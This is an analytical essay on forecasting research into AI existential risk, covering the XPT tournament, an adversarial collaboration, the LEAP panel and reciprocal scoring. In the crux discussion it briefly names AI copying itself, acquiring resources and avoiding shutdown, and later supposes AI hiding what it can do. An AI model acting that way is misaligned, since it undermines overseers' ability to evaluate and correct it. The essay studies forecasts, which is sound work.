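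The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median began at 0.1% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Only one mentioned something like a sceptic's argument, which was a better idea of how often other species have died out since humans arose.

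FRI had four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed.

If poor engagement explained the disagreement, time and effort should have brought the two sides closer. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls in pairs. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but these sceptics clearly didn't lack interest, unlike the forecasters the Metaculus employee described.

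**Different expectations for the next few years.** Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They selected the most promising ones that would be resolved by 2030, and each person forecast the answers and said how each answer would affect their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

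| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |

The two would disagree more if the answer were "yes" and less if it were "no". Their combined forecasts give "yes" a 22% chance, so the gap between them should shrink on average by a little over one percentage point, or about 5%, mostly because Yael would become less worried if nothing happened. No other question that would settle by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap much more.

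The measure counts percentage points, so it can make sceptics with very low estimates look immovable even when they would revise those estimates a lot. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, a tenfold increase. Sceptics expected their estimates to stay about the same because they gave that finding only a 1% chance. Blake was unusual in thinking that the finding was fairly likely but would hardly matter.

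The two groups' long-run expectations were more alike. Both expected AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas to exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Both also saw a large risk over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40% respectively. That risk included extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and a severe drop in human well-being.

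The groups also began with different worldviews. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one appeared, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. Karger thinks the evidence supports the worldview hypothesis and the one about the long run, and counts against the other two.

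The third and fourth results matter most for the selection argument. The phrase about slow change is close to how critics describe superforecasters, and it comes from Tetlock's own institute. But the study can't show that tournaments produced the assumption. FRI chose the sceptics because their estimates were low, so they don't represent superforecasters in general, and two of them weren't superforecasters. The concerned group's comparison with extinct mammals is also a borrowed base rate, and it would make almost any forecaster pessimistic.

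### Waiting for a demonstration

The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. One proposed crux was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend. If they did, the median concerned participant would have cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. Sceptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, whether alarming or reassuring, and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous.

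A separate FRI study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), found a similar preference. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how informative each answer would be about extinction by 2100. Among 23 of the questions they rated, including popular ones from forecasting websites, the most informative to them was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Experts also valued questions about concrete harm, but they cared more than superforecasters did about whether AI was aligned. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because so few people took part.

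Distrusting long theoretical arguments is generally sensible. Such arguments often contain a mistake, and a forecaster who believed all of them would have predicted many disasters that never happened. For most dangers, smaller accidents also come before large ones, giving people time to revise their estimates.

For an unprecedented event, though, the policy almost guarantees a low estimate whatever the true risk, because nobody can have seen AI cause mass deaths before it first happens. If smaller disasters come first, a forecaster who waits for them will raise the estimate in time. If AI becomes dangerous quickly, or hides what it can do, the estimate will still be low when it matters. The habit may therefore reflect a rule about what counts as evidence more than a belief that nothing changes. That rule would have served a forecaster well on almost every question in the ACE tournaments.

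### Expecting change late

The sceptics expected large changes, so a blanket refusal to expect change can't explain these answers. They saw a 90% chance that a technology would overtake people in most paid mental work within the lifetime of children born today, and a nearly one in three chance that AI would eventually do humanity severe harm. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". In the XPT, superforecasters also gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among projects to reduce existential risks.

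The sceptics' answers fit a habit of expecting change late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, so they expected people to remain in charge for another 350 years after that.

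Some sceptics explained the delay by arguing that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. One participant argued that AGI would take longer than experts think, that becoming misaligned would take more time, and that killing everyone would take longer still, so this person worried much more about the 22nd to 24th centuries than the 21st. Each delay is plausible, but the sceptics' arguments don't explain why it should take 350 years rather than decades. FRI lists this gap among its unanswered questions.

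The sceptics' risk estimates are at least consistent with one another. If their 30% over a thousand years came from a constant yearly risk, about 2.7% would fall before 2100. They gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by then, but the 30% also included milder outcomes. The 1% estimate requires the decades after powerful AI arrives to be no more dangerous than the centuries that follow. The concerned group put most of its risk in those decades, when people would have the least experience of controlling AI.

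Sempere's rule of thumb, "things will change more slowly than you think", describes the sceptics' position better than "nothing ever happens" does. In the Carlsmith reviews, superforecasters also readily expected the technology but doubted its consequences, though their doubts were mostly about whether the harm would spread and less about dates. The groups in the collaboration disagreed about more than delay, since they also differed on whether AI would develop harmful goals and how well society would respond.

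The difficulty of killing everyone mattered more here than in the XPT. For an AI disaster that kills over 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, a 32-fold gap, compared with a 250-fold gap for existential catastrophe at the start. These forecasts are more relevant to a reader who cares about billions of deaths and not only about the survival of the species. The groups are still far apart on this measure, but the sceptics sound much less dismissive.

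### Forecasters with good records and high estimates

Samotsvety, Sempere's group, is outside the superforecaster programme but has had the same kind of success on short-term questions. Its members gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first, which is evidence against the idea that such success leads people to give low estimates.

The nearest XPT figure is the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but an AI takeover could happen without any deaths, and not every AI catastrophe would involve a takeover. Carlsmith's fifth premise is a closer match. Multiplying the superforecasters' answers for the first five premises gives about a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. The extra thirty years explain some of the difference from 25%, but surely not a factor of fifty.

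Samotsvety isn't the only exception. Several of the concerned participants in FRI's collaboration had strong public records on short-run questions. Two of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the risk at 15% and 12%, well above Carlsmith's own 5%.

These cases count against any version of the selection argument in which accuracy on short questions requires a habit that rules out high estimates. They don't refute the milder claim that successful forecasters give lower estimates on average. Testing that claim would require comparing forecasters with equally good records who are otherwise alike, and Samotsvety differs from the XPT's superforecasters. It is small, with 13 people contributing to the 25% figure, and its members have probably spent longer on AI and know more about it. They may also have been worried about AI before they had any forecasting record.

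Superforecasters may also give low estimates because they influence one another. The collaboration found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though wanting to agree with one's friends could have the same effect. Many superforecasters worked in the same elite teams and have discussed forecasts with one another for years. Tournaments could therefore have helped produce a shared low estimate, even if they never favoured people who expect little change.

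## Which way superforecasters erred on AI questions that have been settled

A low estimate of AI risk could come from a habit of expecting little change, from not knowing much about AI, or from good judgement. Forecasts for 2100 can't separate these explanations, but each implies a different pattern of mistakes on questions whose answers are already known.

If superforecasters have a general bias towards the status quo, they should have expected too little change in every field. If their problem is ignorance of AI, they should have expected too little change in AI but not elsewhere, and AI experts should mostly have avoided the error. If their judgement is sound, their errors should go in both directions, in AI and elsewhere. A few errors in the same direction wouldn't rule out sound judgement, because someone who misjudges the pace of AI will make the same kind of error on many AI questions.

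### The settled XPT questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on them. Three were about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

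The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

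On every settled question, AI did better than both groups expected. Superforecasters expected an AI to win Olympiad gold eventually, but their median date was 2035, ten years too late. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration may be making the same kind of error, expecting a large change but putting it too far off.

The direction of the superforecasters' error is much clearer than its size. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would show that the results were about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only two to four, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

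Forecasters had made a similar mistake shortly before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. For June 2022 they predicted about 13% on MATH, but the actual score was about 50%. They predicted 57% on MMLU, where the actual score was 68%, and their forecast was slightly low for a test of recognising actions in videos. They were too optimistic only about robustness, the ability to correctly classify images that someone has altered to fool the model.

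Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters did, so his knowledge of the field did not prevent the error. The first results came out around the time the XPT began, so participants could have known that forecasters had underestimated AI progress, but most of them still underestimated it.

Some of the superforecasters' written reasons look very much like status quo thinking. Teams that expected cheap AI training runs argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, which is a no-change forecast. They also argued that the growth others pointed to couldn't continue for long, which is a reason not to extrapolate the trend.

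### The opposite error on climate technology

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

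Superforecasters expected too little change in AI and too much in climate technology, so a bias strong enough to make them underestimate change in every field can't explain their errors. But they expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them more wrong than the experts about AI and less wrong about climate technology. They may lean towards the status quo relative to experts, even in fields where they expect too much change.

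The climate results also complicate the explanation that superforecasters erred because they knew too little about AI. Experts gave higher probabilities to the AI outcomes, as that explanation implies, but their forecasts for green technology were worse than the superforecasters'. Perhaps people who work in a field tend to expect more from it, and in AI those higher expectations happened to be more accurate. These results can't show how much of the AI experts' advantage came from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

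### Overall accuracy

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate XPT groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. This counts against the critics' charge of status quo bias, because predicting no change on every question in this set would have been at least as accurate overall as their forecasts were. The no-change forecast suited the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, but it would have done badly on the MATH benchmark.

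The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so if all participants underestimate AI, their median will too.

Participants' accuracy didn't correlate with their estimates of existential risk, which also suggests that low estimates didn't come from generally poor judgement. But the overall accuracy score could hide a preference for the status quo, since expecting less change made forecasts about AI less accurate and forecasts about climate technology more accurate. A better test would be to check whether the participants who most underestimated AI also gave it the lowest chance of causing extinction.

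### Forecasts since 2025

XPT participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. More recent forecasts come from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

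The early results repeated the XPT pattern. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while experts were somewhat better. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, but the individual misses are easy to check:

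- Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026.
- Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 was also well above the average in all three groups. AI reached 53% a year early.
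- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It reached $100 billion in July.

The greatest surprise was in mathematics, where hardly anyone forecast well. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems with million-dollar rewards. In a separate survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind. OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Even Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Because AI researchers were also wrong, by nearly three decades, superforecasters' error can't be due only to their unfamiliarity with AI or to habits they learned in tournaments.

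Todd blames two more ordinary mistakes for those early forecasts of slow progress. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a pace about halfway between the old and new trends, which is sensible when a speedup may not last. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. If a model improves from 2% to 4%, reaching 20% may seem years away, but when scores grow exponentially, going from 10% to 20% takes the same time as going from 2% to 4%.

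Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another survey's predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. Respondents were too low on tests of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), too high on a test of fixing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research. Sound judgement should produce errors in both directions. The respondents presumably followed AI closely, so their success lends some support to the explanation that superforecasters erred because they knew too little about AI.

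Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This covers only a short period, but superforecasters' doubts in the Carlsmith reviews were mostly about what advanced AI would do after it arrived, and an error about test scores is little evidence against those doubts.

### Signs of correction

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI. Nine months after first asking how important AI will be by 2040, LEAP repeated the question. Panelists answered on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of people who responded both times, along with other forecasts from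 spring 2026. The forecasts in the table's third and last rows come from other 2026 LEAP surveys.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| AI beats superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
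| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |

Superforecasters raised their rating by 0.39, almost twice as much as experts, and halved the gap between the groups. They now expect faster progress than experts on several newer questions. If AI becomes better than nearly all professionals at non-physical work this century, superforecasters' median forecast is that this will happen in 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median.

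Most other forecasters were moving in the same direction, so the superforecasters' readiness to move is weaker evidence against a status quo bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates. One expert survey moved by 13 years in a single year.

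Superforecasters may still not have corrected enough. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts and finds the longest ones that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts and the public gave almost the same forecast as superforecasters, so the mistake was no longer specific to superforecasters.

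ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters at forecasting. Superforecasters' median date for losing to AI was 2028, the earliest of the three groups, but this may not reflect a high opinion of AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought AI would win early because of the benchmark's design. It compares human scores from 2024 with many AI entries on new questions, and it includes a lot of weather, sport and financial data.

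Even so, they were probably too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were about level with superforecasters. One system ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

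### Have they raised their estimates of risk?

The 70% forecast in the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters expect nothing to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they also gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035, which implies about a 35% chance within nine years. But an event that kills a tenth of humanity would cause about 16 million times as many deaths as one that kills 50 people, so a forecaster can be confident of the smaller event and still put the larger one near zero.

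For that larger catastrophe, the institute's summary gives medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved from the roughly 2% they gave in the XPT. Most superforecasters still seem fairly optimistic about AI's overall effects, despite faster progress. In the spring survey, about 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

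LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts gave 12% on a similar question in 2022, before four years of unexpectedly fast progress. Experts as a whole are unlikely to have become less worried over that period. LEAP draws on a much broader range of professions, and the XPT's experts included many people with ties to effective altruism. Part of the original gap between superforecasters and experts therefore probably reflected which experts FRI had recruited.

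The same announcement introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median forecast for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the LEAP experts' estimate. The best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on short-range questions, so this is another sign that skill at such questions doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate. It is weak evidence about who is right, though, because the models learned from human writing that includes a lot of argument about AI risk.

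FRI's study of biological risk shows more directly how a mistake about AI's abilities can affect an estimate of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the annual risk of people causing an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants didn't expect models to do this until after 2030.

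Further testing showed that an OpenAI model had already reached that level in April 2025. By their own reasoning, participants should have immediately raised their estimates about fivefold. Superforecasters and experts have tended to agree on how much AI contributes to biological risk, so their wide disagreement over extinction doesn't extend to every danger from AI.

### From benchmark scores to extinction

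Superforecasters' own answers allow a rough calculation of how much their errors about AI progress matter for extinction. In the survey after the XPT, their medians were 0.225% for extinction by 2100, 1% for the same outcome if AGI existed by 2070, and 13% for AGI by 2070. Treating the medians as one person's beliefs, and calling the risk without AGI *x*,

0.13 × 1% + 0.87*x* = 0.225%

so *x* is about 0.11%. Suppose they now gave AGI by 2070 a 60% chance. Their estimate of extinction would become 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%. That is almost three times the original figure, but still well below the 2% that AI experts gave in the same survey. Even certainty that AGI was coming would only bring it to 1%.

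The 60% is illustrative but plausible. LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and even odds that it would arrive by 2047 if it came at all, which makes about 40% by 2047. But LEAP uses a less demanding definition that leaves out physical work, and it asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. FRI had to revise its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader noticed that it had presented people's predictions of the panel's later verdict as their own probabilities of the events.

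The calculation also assumes the 1% is right, but someone who was wrong about when AGI would arrive may also be wrong about how dangerous it would be. If AGI comes in 2035 rather than 2069, people will have less time to prepare, and there will be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The same fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from 0.38% to 1.9%.

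Safety research could also progress more slowly than forecasters expect. Robustness was the one area in Steinhardt's contest where they expected too much progress, but a single image benchmark from 2022 is weak evidence. Faster capabilities and slower safety work than predicted would each make the world more dangerous.

Underestimated test scores support a much higher risk of extinction only if one also believes that capable AI would develop harmful goals, that people would fail to stop it, and that it could kill nearly everyone. None of the settled questions tested those beliefs. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will have badly underestimated the pace of AI again, but that would not show what AGI would go on to do.

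## How Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute reply

Questions that have already resolved can't show who is right about extinction, so Tetlock, Karger and their fellow XPT organisers have had to defend the tournament's estimates in other ways. They accept much of the critics' case but suspect that the most worried participants were biased too. They have also developed a way to score forecasts when no outcome is available.

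### What they concede

Three months before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues wrote that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because questions about extinction settle too late to be useful and questions that settle quickly may have little to do with extinction. This criticism of the questions supports the weak version of the selection argument, but it doesn't imply that tournaments favour people who expect little change.

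The same 2022 report answers the objection that forecasts soon become no better than chance as they reach further into the future. It argues that forecasters don't have to see far ahead if they notice early signs of danger in time for governments to act, and that tournaments could save a great many lives even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead.

That is a fair defence of holding tournaments, but it doesn't support the 0.38% forecast, which is for 78 years ahead. It also depends on finding early signs that distinguish a dangerous future from a safe one, which the XPT mostly failed to do. In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Even someone who predicted those questions perfectly would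 learn little about which group was right.

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike those they had been tested on. Its chief executive has since written of being underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress. The institute now hopes to use LEAP, its monthly panel, to identify the people who forecast AI best.

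This is a sensible response to the charge that superforecasters earned their track record on the wrong subject. But it could introduce the opposite bias. AI has recently moved faster than most people expected, so a contest held now will favour people who expect fast change, and they may keep expecting it after progress slows.

### The charge against worried forecasters

In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that the worried participants were also biased. Neither side persuaded the other, although ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after four months of sharing evidence. This is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when there is little risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback".

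Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but less extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how much long-range risk other people would see.

However, someone with good reasons to worry would also give forecasts like these. Most arguments for AI risk concern systems far more capable than those of 2022, so a worried forecaster had no particular reason to expect disaster by 2024. Karger made a similar point in the 2024 interview when he said that near the start of a curve, it is very hard to tell whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially. Suppose one forecaster expects a quantity to start at 1 and grow by 1 each year, while another expects it to double each year. Both predict 2 after one year, but after ten years they predict 11 and 1,024. A forecaster can therefore be extreme only in the long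 run without being motivated by fear of embarrassment.

The pattern also depends on how one measures extremity. The table gives the median forecasts for three dates.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
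| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.9 |

The groups' forecasts differ most for 2100 when measured in percentage points but most for 2030 when measured as ratios, even though FRI had set money aside to reward accurate forecasts for 2030. This doesn't contradict the journal paper, because the AI experts as a group are not the same people as the most convinced participants. But it does show that disagreement isn't always more extreme on long-range questions.

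The explanation also applies to sceptics, who faced no more risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 than worried participants did. If people can believe what they like about distant questions, some will believe that nothing will happen. Six superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

Fear of being wrong does not always improve a forecast. Nearly everyone expected too little AI progress on the settled questions, so if that fear held down the worried participants' short-range forecasts, it may have made them less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on settled questions and beliefs about existential risk, which makes it unlikely that the worried participants were worse forecasters.

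People tend to assume that others think as they do, which probably explains why the worried forecasters overestimated how worried others would be. Still, someone who expects an argument to convince careful listeners, and finds that it doesn't, has some reason to wonder whether the argument is as strong as it seemed.

Participants have suggested tiredness as another reason why opinions barely moved. They had been forecasting for months by the time superforecasters and experts began to argue with each other, and one recalled that nobody had to post on the forum at that stage. But FRI's 2023 collaboration had much better engagement and also produced little agreement, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

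The charge is a reason to put less trust in the experts' estimate of 3%, but not to put more trust in the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the experts could be too worried and the superforecasters too complacent.

### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful work on questions that nobody can settle. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is, so feedback takes days instead of decades.

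Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to converge on.

People could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could guess zero without thinking, find 100 million in a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling, and any of these would win if all three chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and everyone expects such work to lead to the same number, Bob and Charlie have to do it too to match her.

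The paper also gives a mathematical model. Let θ be the true value and θᵢ one forecaster's own estimate of it, which contains some random error. The forecaster reports *f*, and the average of everyone's reports is *f̄*. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the forecaster wants to make this as small as possible:

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)²

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best report is a weighted average:

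*f* = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of *f̄*) / (α + π)

If everyone's errors are random and independent, a forecaster's own estimate, θᵢ, is their best guess of both the truth and the others' average. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

The result changes if the other forecasters share a bias. Suppose their estimates are all off by *b*, and one forecaster has noticed. This forecaster expects the others' average to be θᵢ + *b*, so the best report becomes

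θᵢ + π*b* / (α + π)

The forecaster now has a reason to move towards the others' mistake. Suppose one person correctly puts a risk at 3%, while the others' estimates centre on 0.38%. If that person cares equally about truth and the prize, the best report is 1.69%. If the prize matters nine times as much, it is 0.64%. People who share the bias without noticing it face no penalty.

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters might adjust their answers if they expect others to be biased. They reply that this stops being a winning strategy when the others have strong track records, and that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. This reply works for familiar questions, but it holds for AI extinction only if the track record carries over, which the critics deny.

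### What the validation tested

The main evidence for the method is an online experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people and analysed the answers of 1,284, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and the oil price.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, the five most accurate people would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers would draw the winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

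The table shows median errors in standard deviations, measured from the average error of the group with random prizes. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
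| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match superforecasters were as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and both groups did better than people with no reason to be accurate. On the second measure, those who tried to match superforecasters did slightly worse than those who tried to match reality. This difference may not mean much, because the second measure adds up the squared distance of all five percentiles from the outcome, which favours narrow ranges.

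The last row helps explain why the method worked. Superforecasters were the most accurate group on these questions, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well would also be close to the truth. If superforecasters had shared a bias, the people who best predicted their forecasts would have copied it. The experiment shows that an accurate panel's forecasts can substitute for actual outcomes over four weeks, but it can't show whether superforecasters would be accurate about 2100.

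A second study used the method on questions without answers. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved that year.

They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked against the actual numbers. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That miss was unremarkable, since the outcome was close to their 75th percentile. Their miss for 2021 was much larger. They expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by the end of September.

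One pandemic can't establish a general bias, and the teams agreed closely on the ranking of policies, not on the number of deaths. But the result shows that people with excellent records can make the same mistake, in this case expecting too few deaths, while reciprocal scoring rewards them for agreeing.

Some evidence also suggests that the method leads people to adjust their answers. Of 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at 15%, so most of the distortions were probably small.

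### Why the best scorers saw less risk

In the XPT, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. FRI has described the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger explained in the 2024 interview that the reward applied to the predictions about other people. The published medians mainly use people's own beliefs, so the 0.38% is not a prediction of other superforecasters' answers, and reciprocal scoring didn't directly push it towards the group's view.

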